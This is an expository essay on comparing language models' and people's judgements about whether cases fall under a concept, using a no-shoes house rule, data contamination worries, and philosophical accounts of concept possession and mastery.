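# How closely language models' concept application matches human concept use

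## Applying a concept, and two questions to ask of a model

Applying a concept means judging whether a case falls under it, for example whether an electric scooter is a vehicle, whether a witness knew something or only guessed it, or whether a guest broke a house rule. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce such judgements when asked, and researchers have begun to give the same cases to models and people and compare the answers. Some of them call the field machine psychology because it borrows its methods from experiments on people.

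Comparing a model's answers with people's bears on two questions, whether the model applies the concept competently and whether it responds as people do. A model can do either without the other, as the example of an ordinary house rule shows, so matching answers don't by themselves establish both.

### A rule about shoes

The owner of a flat forbids shoes indoors because she wants a clean floor. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) takes this rule from earlier experiments with people and describes four cases that can arise under it. The labels in the last column come from *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023), which reports experiments on how people judge rule-breaking.

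| The visitor | Violates the text? | Violates the purpose? | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| wears dirty boots | yes | yes | text-and-purpose |
| wears brand-new shoes | yes | no | text-only |
| is barefoot, with very dirty feet | no | yes | purpose-only |
| is barefoot, with clean feet | no | no | neither |

The text is the rule's literal wording, and the purpose is what its maker wanted it to achieve. The two give the same verdict on the boots and the clean bare feet, but they conflict in the other two cases. The visitor in new shoes does what the owner forbade but leaves the floor spotless, while the visitor with dirty feet obeys the wording and tracks dirt across the living room.

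Courts face the same conflict. Flanagan and colleagues describe how Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for Irish citizenship under a statute that required a year's "continuous residence". In 2019 the High Court took this to mean unbroken physical presence, so even a day trip abroad would have disqualified an applicant. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel. Ignorance of English or the law presumably does not explain the disagreement.

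### Concepts, extensions and vignettes

The example of the flat involves the concept of breaking a rule. It also involves the concept of a shoe, since someone has to decide whether slippers count. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the second view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. An experiment that compares verdicts observes how cases are sorted and can leave open what underlies the sorting, although what else competence with a concept requires is a separate dispute.

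A concept's extension is the set of all the cases it covers. Applying a concept means judging whether something belongs to that set, and the judgement can be wrong. A host who mistakes a guest's moccasins for thick socks has misapplied the concept of a shoe, but the moccasins still belong to the concept's extension.

The extension of "broke the shoe rule" depends on how a person weighs the rule's text and its purpose. Someone who goes by the text alone would include the boots and the new shoes, while someone who goes by the purpose alone would include the boots and the dirty feet. A third person might count only acts that violate both, which are just the boots, and a fourth might count acts that violate either, which are all the cases except the clean feet. All four agree about the boots and the clean feet, so they would all get perfect scores on a test that used only those two cases, even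 though they have different ideas of what it is to break a rule. Only the new shoes and the dirty feet, where text and purpose conflict, can distinguish them. Most real people probably fit none of these descriptions exactly. They may consider both factors but give more weight to one, which is a good reason to ask for a rating and not just a yes or a no.

Experimenters usually present a case as a vignette. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, describe vignettes as short descriptions of situations or persons that researchers show to respondents to elicit their judgements, systematically varying the important characteristics from one vignette to the next. A vignette for the flat might read: "Ana does not allow shoes in her flat because she wants to keep the floor clean. Tom walks in wearing shoes that he has just taken out of the box." Respondents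 then rate how far they agree that Tom broke the rule. In the first experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, the agreement scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

If the experimenter replaces the new shoes with dirty boots and changes nothing else, any consistent change in the average rating must come from that replacement. The format also suits language models very well, because a vignette is a few lines of text that a person and a model can receive in exactly the same form.

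### What a language model does with a vignette

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). During training, the model receives passages from books, encyclopedias, academic articles and websites, and predicts the next token in each. Its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. It repeats this step billions of times. To answer a question, the trained model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again, a procedure that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls "astonishingly simple".

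Developers then train the model further. In one common method, people rank alternative responses, and developers use those rankings to reward the kind of output that people prefer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). People therefore shape a model's answers both by writing the training text and by judging the output, so we should expect some resemblance to human answers whether or not the model understands the concept in question.

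After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it does not learn from the vignettes it processes in an experiment. A researcher who submits the shoe vignette a hundred times in separate runs gets a hundred draws from one model, not answers from a hundred respondents. The draws can still differ, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature *T*, the chance of picking a token is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the answer must be a single digit and the model gives 0.7 to "7", 0.2 to "6" and 0.1 to "5". At a temperature of 1, the software picks the digits with those probabilities. At 0.5 the probabilities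 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of "7" approaches 1. The spread of a model's responses therefore depends partly on a setting the experimenter chooses, which has no equivalent for human respondents.

The model's input usually includes more than the vignette, often a system prompt that comes first and tells the model what role to take or how to format its answer. Nunes and colleagues use one that reads, "You are a participant in a study about rule violation," and another that tells the model to reply with only a number. Neither is relevant to whether Tom broke Ana's rule.

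Each model also has a training cut-off, the date after which no text entered its training data. Nunes and colleagues list October 2023 for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they tested and January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A vignette from a journal article published in early 2023 could therefore be in both models' training data, but one first published in March 2026 could not be in either. A model can still find newer text if it has access to the web, and commercial products often add a search tool to the underlying model.

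Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers call them reasoning models. For the new shoes, such a model might write that new shoes are still shoes, then that these ones carry no dirt, before giving a rating. Without these steps, the first token of the output can be the rating.

Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy to infer that a program cannot have concepts because it merely predicts tokens. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument needs a further premise, supported by evidence, that a next-token predictor cannot carry out whatever process applying a concept requires. This objection does not show that models do have concepts, and finding out requires examining what trained models do.

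### Four combinations

Competence is the ability to apply a concept correctly across cases, including new ones. Human-likeness is the degree to which a model's responses match those of people given the same cases, including their mistakes. Nunes and colleagues hold that human-likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. If they are right, a model should be able to have both, either one without the other, or neither. The examples below are invented.

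| | Responds as people do | Does not respond as people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Applies the concept competently** | The model rates the boots as a violation and the clean feet as none, and its ratings of the two conflicting cases lie close to the human average. It does equally well with rules it has never met. | Near the end of a long survey, many people skim past the word "barefoot" and judge the dirty-footed visitor as if she wore shoes. The model's rating reflects the word. |
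| **Does not apply it competently** | The model reproduces the average human rating for every published shoe vignette. When the rule concerns hats in a library, its answers are haphazard. | The model rates every vignette that contains the word "shoes" as a violation, including one in which the visitor leaves her shoes at the door. |

In the top right cell, a model departs from human answers but still applies the concept properly. People tend to resist this possibility because human beings made the concept. In the invented example, the human answers differ because people were inattentive. Inattention is a performance factor, something that affects a response without being part of competence, and the same people would correct themselves if someone pointed out the word they had missed.

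Other departures from human answers are harder to excuse. Suppose that people, reading carefully, mostly say that the new shoes break the rule, and a model's answers are mostly the opposite. Unlike a sum, this question has no official answer. How people use a concept is a large part of the evidence for which cases it covers, so their considered answers are relevant to whether the model is competent, even though competence and human-likeness are separate questions. How strong this evidence is depends on what produced the human answers.

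Which of the two matters more depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who hopes to use a model in place of survey participants needs it to apply concepts as people do, including their mistakes. If Ana ever delegates the enforcement of her rule, she presumably wants it applied well, without the mistakes that tired respondents make. A court presumably wants the same. Nunes and colleagues quote the American judge Kevin Newsom, who in 2024 urged judges to consider whether and how language models might inform the interpretation of legal texts.

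### Memorised answers

The bottom left cell is the standing worry about all research of this kind. Psychologists publish their vignettes, often with the responses that people gave. Nunes and colleagues point out that the vignettes in earlier studies comparing models with people on rules were all online before the models' training cut-offs. They compare this to an exam that repeats the homework questions. A student could get the same high mark by learning the subject or by memorizing the answers. The usual name for this problem is data contamination, which means that the training data included the test questions.

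In the extreme case, a program could store the average human rating for each of the four shoe vignettes and look up the answer. Its ratings would match the human ones perfectly on those vignettes, but nothing in the program would connect a rating with whether the visitor wore shoes or whether the floor got dirty. It would have no rating for a fifth visitor who arrives with clean plastic covers over muddy boots. Anyone who understands the rule can see the issue, which is that she is wearing shoes but the floor will stay clean. A slightly more sophisticated program might find the stored vignette with the most similar wording, the one about dirty boots, and print its rating, ignoring the plastic covers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an arithmetic example of the same limitation, in which a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply the answer to 13 × 12.

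Philosophers knew the general point long before language models existed. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a good reply to anything an interrogator might ask. Its conversation would be indistinguishable from an adult's. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers nevertheless deny that it would be intelligent, because it only retrieves what other people worked out, and intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its answers.

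A model that was trained on the vignettes may still have the concept, just as a law student who knows the leading cases by heart may be an excellent lawyer. Because either competence or memorisation could explain a good score on those vignettes, researchers need cases with no stored answer to choose between them. Such cases are easy to produce. Even for a single rule about shoes, a vignette with only twenty details, each of which can go one of two ways, has more than a million versions. If a model's verdicts on fresh cases keep changing correctly with the details, simple look-up becomes a poor explanation of them.

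Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads, since models can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. But they still recommend treating the Blockhead hypothesis as the one to refute. They doubt that behaviour alone can settle the matter, because Blockhead's behaviour is perfect by stipulation, and they think researchers must also examine how a model processes information internally.

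## What it takes to be competent with a concept

If a language model applies a concept correctly but gets its answers the way Blockhead does, whether it is competent with the concept depends on what competence is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some explain it by a person's ability to sort cases, some by the inferences she draws, and some by her membership of a community that has the concept. Jerry Fodor thought at least the first two approaches were mistaken. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because some of these accounts describe what it takes to have a concept at all and others describe what it takes to understand it well.

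### Possession and mastery

Almost everyone has the concept of an animal, but many people do not know that sponges are animals. In *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, Verdejo (2018) uses this example, among others, to distinguish possessing a concept from mastering it. Someone who possesses a concept can think thoughts that contain it, and possession is all or nothing. Mastery is comprehensive knowledge of the concept's content, so people can fall short of it to varying degrees, and those who do may systematically misapply the concept.

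It is hard to do without the distinction between having a concept and being right about the things it applies to. John Dalton, the founder of atomic theory, believed that atoms were indivisible. It seems much better to say that he had the concept of an atom and was wrong about atoms than to say that he lacked the concept. If he had lacked it, nobody today could disagree with him about whether atoms can be split, because he would have been thinking about something else.

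Philosophers use "possession" differently. Christopher Peacocke, who has developed the most elaborate account of it, wrote in the 1990s as if only full mastery counted as possession, although Verdejo thinks he has since relaxed this. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, equates "determinate" possession with understanding a concept, and explains possession by reliable patterns in a person's intuitions. Competence is closer to mastery than to mere possession. A model's wrong verdicts therefore count against its competence but don't show that it lacks the concept, and an argument that it possesses a concept doesn't show that it will apply the concept well.

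### Sorting

On the sorting account, having the concept of a dog means being able to tell dogs from everything else. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, complains that cognitive psychologists routinely take this for granted. The account's best example is the concept of red. If a man cannot tell red things from green ones by looking, it is at least plausible that he lacks the concept, however much he has read about it. The account does not work for "and", which picks out nothing to sort, so its defenders usually restrict it to concepts that people apply by observation.

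Even there, the account can reasonably require only that people recognise good examples in good conditions. Fodor remarks that "only God has the concept DOG" if having it requires sorting every dog correctly. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and others might look so much like cats that no human could tell the difference.

The more serious objection is that a person can sort correctly by the wrong concept. Suppose all the dogs in some town bark and nothing else does. A resident who has the concept of a barker, but not of a dog, will still sort the town's animals perfectly into dogs and non-dogs. The obvious remedy is to test the resident on a silent dog or a barking seal, for the same reason that Ana's new-shoes and dirty-feet cases were more informative than the boots.

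Lovering and Pavlick (2022) found something similar in image-recognition networks. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, they generated images in 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy edge, and checked whether the networks gave the label that the definition dictated. The networks did very well. In a second set of images, colour played the role of barking. Each class tended to have its own colour, which was not part of its definition, and all the networks did worse. A failure to sort correctly can also mislead us about whether someone has a concept. When 150 people tried the same labelling task, the majority label was correct only 63% of the time, partly because people found fuzzy edges hard to see. Lovering and Pavlick note that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

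Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, grant that a model trained on language alone has never touched or tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges. On a strict sorting account, such a model therefore lacks the concept of an apple, and certainly that of red. It can still sort descriptions, and a description may be all that anyone has to go on for a concept like breaking a rule. A model that also accepts images can at least try to sort apples and red things as well.

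### Accepting inferences

Peacocke's best-known possession condition is for the concept of conjunction, which English speakers express with "and". A thinker who has this concept must find three kinds of inference compelling because of their form, without needing a further reason: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p together with q to "p and q". Fodor, who quotes the condition in order to attack it, illustrates the general idea with a more everyday example. If an old woman swallowed a tree, it follows that she swallowed something vegetable, which doesn't follow if she swallowed a fly. If someone saw no reason to draw that conclusion about the tree, we would have grounds to doubt that he had the concept of a tree.

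The difficulty is to name an inference that everyone who has the concept must accept. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argues that there is none. Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, report the argument at length, and it comes to this:

1. If understanding a word required assent to some sentence, everyone who understood the word would assent to that sentence. "Every vixen is a vixen" is about as safe a candidate as one could find.
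2. Peter, a logician, believes that "Every F is a G" entails that there is at least one F. He has also spent too much time on the internet and come to believe that there are no vixens. He therefore does not assent to "Every vixen is a vixen".
3. Peter nevertheless understands the sentence. He has an odd theory of logic and a false belief about foxes, but his use of the words is connected closely enough with ours for him to take part in the same practice.
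4. So understanding the sentence does not require assent to it, and similar stories will dispose of other candidates.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Williamson supports it with the real case of Vann McGee, who published an argument against modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and p to q. McGee is an expert on conditionals, so it would be strange to claim that he does not understand the word "if".

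Rattan and Wikforss concede that the argument defeats any strict requirement of assent. They reply that full understanding may still require assent, and that Peter and McGee understand incompletely. Williamson had anticipated this reply, and says that the distinction between full and incomplete understanding belongs to cases where laymen defer to experts, and that McGee doesn't defer to anyone. Rattan and Wikforss answer that an expert's grasp can also be incomplete, in ways that only critical reflection and deep disagreement bring out. They may be right, but the requirement then becomes a very demanding condition on mastery. They also describe a looser view, on which understanding constrains a person's assents taken together without requiring any particular one. This version is probably the most useful for testing a model, since it implies that a tester should ask many questions and not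 rest the verdict on one of them.

Williamson had earlier disputed some philosophers' claim that one could possess the concept expressed by the slur "Boche" only if one were willing to infer that Germans are cruel. He pointed out that people who reject the inference understand perfectly well what racists say when they use the word. McCullagh's *How to Use a Concept You Reject* accepts this but distinguishes using a concept directly, as in calling Klaus a Boche, from using it to report what someone else says or thinks, as in saying that John called him one. Accepting the inference might be necessary only for direct use. The same distinction applies to researchers' questions to models. Answering "Did Tom break the rule?" requires using the concept directly, while answering "Would most people say that Tom broke the rule?" requires reporting what others would say, and a model could be good at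 such reports without being good at direct use.

A text-trained system has better prospects on this account than on any of the others. Mandelkern and Linzen call connections between words a language model's "stock in trade". A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of many dimensions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024) connects this with an old hypothesis in linguistics, that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill build on this hypothesis. They argue that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words and concepts, and the distances and angles between a model's vectors approximately reproduce those relations, then the model captures an important part of the meaning.

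However, similarity between words doesn't always support inference. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, but nobody should infer one from the other. Millière and Buckner therefore treat it as debatable whether a space of similarities amounts to a conceptual role in the traditional sense. Some inferentialists also require more than links between words. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), the strong form of inferentialism also includes the situations in which people use an expression, and models that process images as well as text may fit that form better.

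### Deferring to experts

Tyler Burge's most famous example, from 1979, is a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Verdejo calls him Bert. Arthritis affects only joints, so Bert is wrong about what arthritis is as well as about his leg. Burge still credits him with the concept, because Bert belongs to a community in which "arthritis" means a disease of the joints and is willing to accept its authority. If he had grown up, with the same body and private thoughts, in a community that also used the word for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different concept and his belief could have been true. On this account, a person can have a concept he only partly understands, provided he stands in the right relation to a community that has it.

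Peacocke objects that possessing a concept takes more than Burge describes. He agrees that Bert meets the conditions for the report "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" to be true, but he regards these as conditions on attributing a belief in words. Verdejo replies that Burge's thought experiment concerns Bert's mental states and not merely how others talk about them, and that neither philosopher explains how someone could have a belief containing a concept he does not possess. Verdejo's argument seems stronger. But the dispute matters less for competence than one might expect, because everyone agrees that Bert would be a poor judge of who has arthritis.

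According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin thinks that a model defers simply by adjusting its use of words to the human usage in its training data. This is an unusual kind of deference. Bert can tell a doctor's judgement from a neighbour's opinion, and a model that gave way to anyone who contradicted it would not be deferring to experts.

### Whether a model's words refer

Burge's example belongs to a tradition called externalism, which holds that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the person's head. Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer the objection that models only manipulate symbols. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who sends the same sentence in a text message. Everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one short article,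 which wrongly credits Peano with a theorem that Gödel proved. Unlike the ants, Luke has still said something about Peano, although it is false.

Luke's word "Peano" is connected to Peano through the history of the name, which runs from the article back through generations of speakers to the man himself. Luke's beliefs can't supply the connection, because his one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. If a model's training text includes the same article and the model produces the same sentence, its input was also text with a history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of sensory contact with the world is no special obstacle to reference. They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

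The main remaining obstacle is intention. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies externalism to AI systems, quotes Saul Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention reference requires must be undemanding and implicit, since small children manage to refer. They leave open whether models have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but disputes that speakers' intentions play no role. Someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature, so reference could still require the intention even if it doesn't require the knowledge.

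Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that generated words can refer derivatively if a suitable causal chain links them to the original text. They allow that even the words of an n-gram model, which picks each word using only the few words before it, can be meaningful in this way. But nobody would trust an n-gram model to enforce a house rule, so showing that a large model's words refer does not show that the model is competent with the concepts they express. As of June 2026, the debate had not resolved this difficulty. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a newer argument by Koch that generated text can inherit reference, at least for proper names and certain other terms, but maintains that externalism leaves something "underdescribed".

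One possible missing element is a standard of correctness. A representation should be able to be wrong about the world, and Millière and Buckner doubt that an inherited causal link is enough for that. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have suggested that training on human feedback might supply the standard, because people then reward or penalise outputs for something other than their fit with more text. Schüle disagrees because he thinks this training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic capabilities largely unchanged. He points out that earlier GPT models showed similar capabilities before developers introduced it.

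### Word to word and word to world

Diego Marconi divides lexical competence, the ability to use words, into inferential and referential competence. This distinction helps to identify what a text-trained system has and lacks. Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, as in giving definitions, finding synonyms, paraphrasing, translating and deducing one statement from another. Referential competence is the ability to connect words with the world, as when someone recognises an object as a chair or fetches the hammer when asked.

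Referential competence, the ability to recognise what a word refers to, is distinct from reference. Hilary Putnam observed that many speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. When such a speaker calls an elm a beech, he says something false, so his word "beech" refers to beeches even though he can't pick one out. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis (2023)* makes a related point that a person can know a certain amount about aardvarks without being able to point one out. A text-only model is in roughly this position with every visible thing. If externalism applies to models, their words would refer to things, but this would not give the models any ability to recognise those things.

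Vignettes do not expose this deficit because they test people and models only on inferences from words to words, such as learning that Tom's shoes are new and concluding that he broke the rule. A model with perfect scores might still be unable to recognise a shoe in Ana's hallway. That would matter a good deal in Ana's home but less in court, where the facts of a case are usually presented in words.

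### Thinking about dogs as dogs

Fodor denies that having a concept requires being able to sort things or draw inferences with it. He says that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as such, that is, as dogs. If dogs happen to be Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking about them as dogs. On this view, no particular piece of knowledge or skill is part of having a concept. Fodor defends the view mostly by attacking the alternatives, with three arguments.

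The argument from analyticity is about which inferences a person must accept to have a concept. If she must accept all the inferences that other people draw with it, then no two people share a concept, since almost everyone has some eccentric belief about almost everything. If she needs to accept only some, there must be a principled way to separate the inferences that belong to the concept from those that merely reflect beliefs about the world. Fodor thinks no one has found such a way because there isn't one.

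Fodor's argument from compositionality is that concepts combine and recognitional abilities don't, so such abilities can't be part of what it is to have a concept. People who can think about pets and about fish can also think about pet fish, and the usual explanation is that the complex concept is built from the simpler ones. Recognition doesn't combine in this way, since a goldfish in a bowl is a good example of a pet fish but not of a pet or of a fish. Fodor also imagines a bluebird that flies at night. It is easiest to see that something is blue in daylight, and to see that it flies at night after dark, so someone who is good at recognising each feature may not be good at recognising the bird.

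Fodor's argument from circularity is that sorting and inference show that a person has a concept only if she already uses that concept to do them. A silent dog can reveal whether someone is sorting dogs or barkers, but no possible figure can reveal whether she is sorting triangles or closed figures with three straight sides, because every figure that is one is also the other. Fodor thinks that a person could still have one of these concepts without the other. She is sorting triangles as triangles only if she uses the concept of a triangle, so she must have it already. The same problem arises for inference. A person might accept "p and q, therefore p" by reflex or as the symptom of a rare disease. Accepting it shows that she has the concept of conjunction only if she does so because she understands "and", which requires having that concept.

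These arguments are stronger against theories of possession than against theories of mastery. Someone who cannot recognise a pet fish may well have the concept, but he has not mastered it. Fodor's own account requires too little, since even his opponents can accept it. Verdejo lists the ability to think of things "as such" as an uncontroversial necessary condition for possessing any concept. Peacocke could agree and then ask what the ability consists in. For conjunction, Fodor answers that it is the ability to think conjunctive thoughts, which does not help anyone find out whether a machine has that ability. He admits that he has not shown his view to be correct, only that the alternatives have serious problems.

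On this account, thinking about dogs as such does not obviously require eyes or any contact with dogs, so training on text does not disqualify a language model. But no number of correct answers about dogs would settle whether the model thinks about them.

### What behavioural tests can show

If competence with a concept is the ability to sort cases that fall under it from cases that don't, correct answers are direct evidence of competence. The remaining doubt is whether the test cases vary enough, both in features that matter to the concept and in features that don't. If competence also requires drawing inferences, a test can record which inferences a model draws. Peacocke also requires that the thinker accept those inferences because of their form, which a single answer can't show. Testing the same form of inference on unfamiliar subject matter would at least make it less likely that the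 model is relying on familiar sentences.

On the deference account, behaviour cannot settle whether someone possesses a concept. In Putnam's Twin Earth story, people on another planet use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on the two planets would pass all the same tests, yet their words refer to different things because the words have different histories. Researchers know the outline of that history for a language model, because people wrote most of its training text. They can test whether the model responds to correction as a member of the community would, and Millière and Buckner call for experiments on this. Verdicts on cases still measure mastery, which Ana needs from anyone who enforces her rule.

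On Fodor's account, behavioural tests can never establish that a system has a concept, because any pattern of verdicts could come from a different concept that covers the same cases, or from no concept at all. Good verdicts can only make it more likely that the system has the internal state that possessing the concept requires. Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on criteria from Fodor's earlier work, so they also examined the internal states of their image networks. They tried to erase one component of a class, such as the fuzzy edge, from a network's internal representation, and checked whether the network then failed on exactly the labels that depended on it. The networks did not pass this test, although they had passed tests of whether they used the same component across different images and whether one component could be removed without damaging the others. The failure may reflect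 a limit of the method, which erased only linearly encoded information. Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the represented components cause the networks' labels until better tools exist.

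## Sensitivity to relevant differences and robustness to irrelevant ones

Someone who has mastered a concept should change her verdict about whether it applies when a relevant detail changes, and keep her verdict when only irrelevant details change. Nunes and colleagues judge language models by this standard. They write that competence "presupposes" both sensitivity and robustness, which makes the two necessary for competence but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

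### Counting changed verdicts

We can treat a person or program that applies a concept as a function *f* that takes a case and returns yes or no. Let *c* be the function that returns the correct verdict. Two cases *x* and *y* are a relevant pair if they differ in a single feature and *c*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*y*). They are an irrelevant pair if they differ only in features that don't affect the correct verdict. In a relevant pair for Ana's rule against shoes, Tom crosses the living room in muddy boots in one case, and in clean socks with his boots left at the door in the other. In an irrelevant pair, he wears the muddy boots in both cases but arrives on a Tuesday in one and a Thursday in the other.

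Sensitivity is the share of relevant pairs on which *f* changes its verdict in the right direction, and robustness is the share of irrelevant pairs on which *f* keeps its verdict. Suppose a researcher writes 20 pairs of each kind and tests four hypothetical appliers on them. The contrarian in the last row works out the correct verdict every time and gives the opposite.

| Applier | Changes on relevant pairs | Changes on irrelevant pairs | Difference in rates | Difference if only changes in the right direction count |
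|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always answers yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | about 10 | about 10 | about 0 | about −0.25 |
| Contrarian | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program that always answers yes is perfectly robust, and the coin-flipper changes its verdict on half of the relevant pairs, so a researcher who measured only one of the two rates might give either program some credit. Subtracting the rate of changed verdicts on irrelevant pairs from the rate on relevant pairs removes that credit, because the always-yes program then scores zero and the coin-flipper averages zero. With 20 pairs of each kind, luck typically moves the coin-flipper's score by only about 0.16, so luck can't plausibly explain Model A's 0.8.

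The contrarian changes its verdict exactly when it should but gets every case wrong, so the changes must also go in the right direction. The contrarian would score zero on ordinary accuracy, but the program that always answers yes could still score well. If 90 out of 100 vignettes describe violations, that program is right 90% of the time.

Failures can be informative even when the score is good. Model A's two missed pairs may be unrelated errors, but if both involve clean plastic covers over muddy boots, it has probably missed something about the rule. Its two changed verdicts on irrelevant pairs may be sampling noise. A model that answers yes to a vignette 90% of the time will give different answers in 18% of pairs of runs on the same vignette (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so it is worth measuring first how often a model's verdict changes when the vignette is repeated unchanged.

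### Who decides what is relevant

All of this assumes that the researcher already knows *c*. A feature is relevant to a concept if changing it can change whether a case falls under the concept, so the researcher has to apply the concept herself to list the relevant features. The test then seems to measure only whether the model agrees with her.

Ana's rule shows how much this can matter. The four people judged violations by the rule's text, its purpose, both or either. If two visitors differ only in whether they wear shoes, or only in whether they dirty the floor, that difference never changes all four people's verdicts. For example, the person who goes by the text and the one who requires both violations judge dirty boots and dirty bare feet differently, but the other two count both visitors as rule-breakers. A researcher who calls this pair relevant therefore sides with the first two people.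 The muddy boots and clean socks avoid this problem only because taking off the boots removes both violations at once. The problem affects robustness much less, since all four people agree that the day of the week does not matter.

One solution is to have an expert list the relevant differences. This works well where a definition fixes the concept, as with triangles or the invented classes in Lovering and Pavlick's image tests. For most other concepts, experts disagree too, as the Irish judges did about whether a day trip abroad mattered to "continuous residence".

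A researcher could instead ask a large sample of people and count a feature as relevant if it changes their answers. For concepts like breaking a rule, this is probably the best evidence available. But defining relevance this way goes too far, because it equates competence with answering as people do, even when people are wrong. It would make the fuzzy edges that volunteers overlooked in Lovering and Pavlick's images irrelevant to classes whose definitions mention those edges. It would also make a reminder to answer within four seconds relevant to whether Tom broke the rule, if the reminder changed enough people's answers.

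Or she could ask what the concept is for. People distinguish poisonous mushrooms from edible ones to avoid falling ill, so toxicity matters and colour doesn't, except as a sign of toxicity. This justifies the list without relying on anyone's verdicts about particular mushrooms. But for Ana's rule it assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because judging relevance by what a rule is for already favours the rule's purpose over its text.

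None of these replies removes the circularity, but I doubt it is vicious, because people can be sure that a visitor's name is irrelevant without having any theory of rule-breaking.

 

It makes sense to start with pairs on which stipulation, human responses and function all agree, and to report results on other pairs as conditional on a stated view of the concept. A model that fails the agreed pairs is not competent by any of these three standards. If a model passes them and differs from people only on the disputed pairs, calling it incompetent requires an argument about the concept, and more data about the model can't provide one.

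### What finitely many verdicts leave open

Even a researcher who knew *c* could test only some of the cases. With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2^*n* possible cases. Each case can get either verdict, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible concepts. Ana's two factors give 4 cases and 16 concepts. Knowing someone's verdicts on the boots and the clean feet rules out all but 4 of those concepts, which are the ideas of the four people above. With twenty features, verdicts on a thousand different cases would still leave 2^1,047,576 possible concepts.

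The same problem arises when people make rules. Suppose a restaurant owner has thrown out three noisy pet dogs. She may object to dogs, to noisy animals or to pets. Nunes and colleagues' vignettes include a blind man with a well-trained guide dog and a customer with a naughty pet monkey. Her verdicts on these would show whether she objects to dogs as such, but she would also have to judge a quiet pet cat to show whether she objects to noisy animals or to pets. If she puts up a sign banning dogs, she has chosen a generalisation that excludes the harmless guide dog and admits the monkey. Schauer (1993) argues in *The Entrenchment of Generalizations* that people in conversation revise a generalisation when it does not suit the case at hand, whereas rules are entrenched generalisations, which keep their force even then. The owner's past decisions therefore do not show which generalisation she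 had in mind or whether she would stick to it when a guide dog arrived.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes how Saul Kripke found the same problem in arithmetic. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. Her earlier sums fit both functions. Appealing to a general rule for adding doesn't settle which one she meant, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule in the same way. Her dispositions to answer new sums don't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from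 addition only for those numbers.

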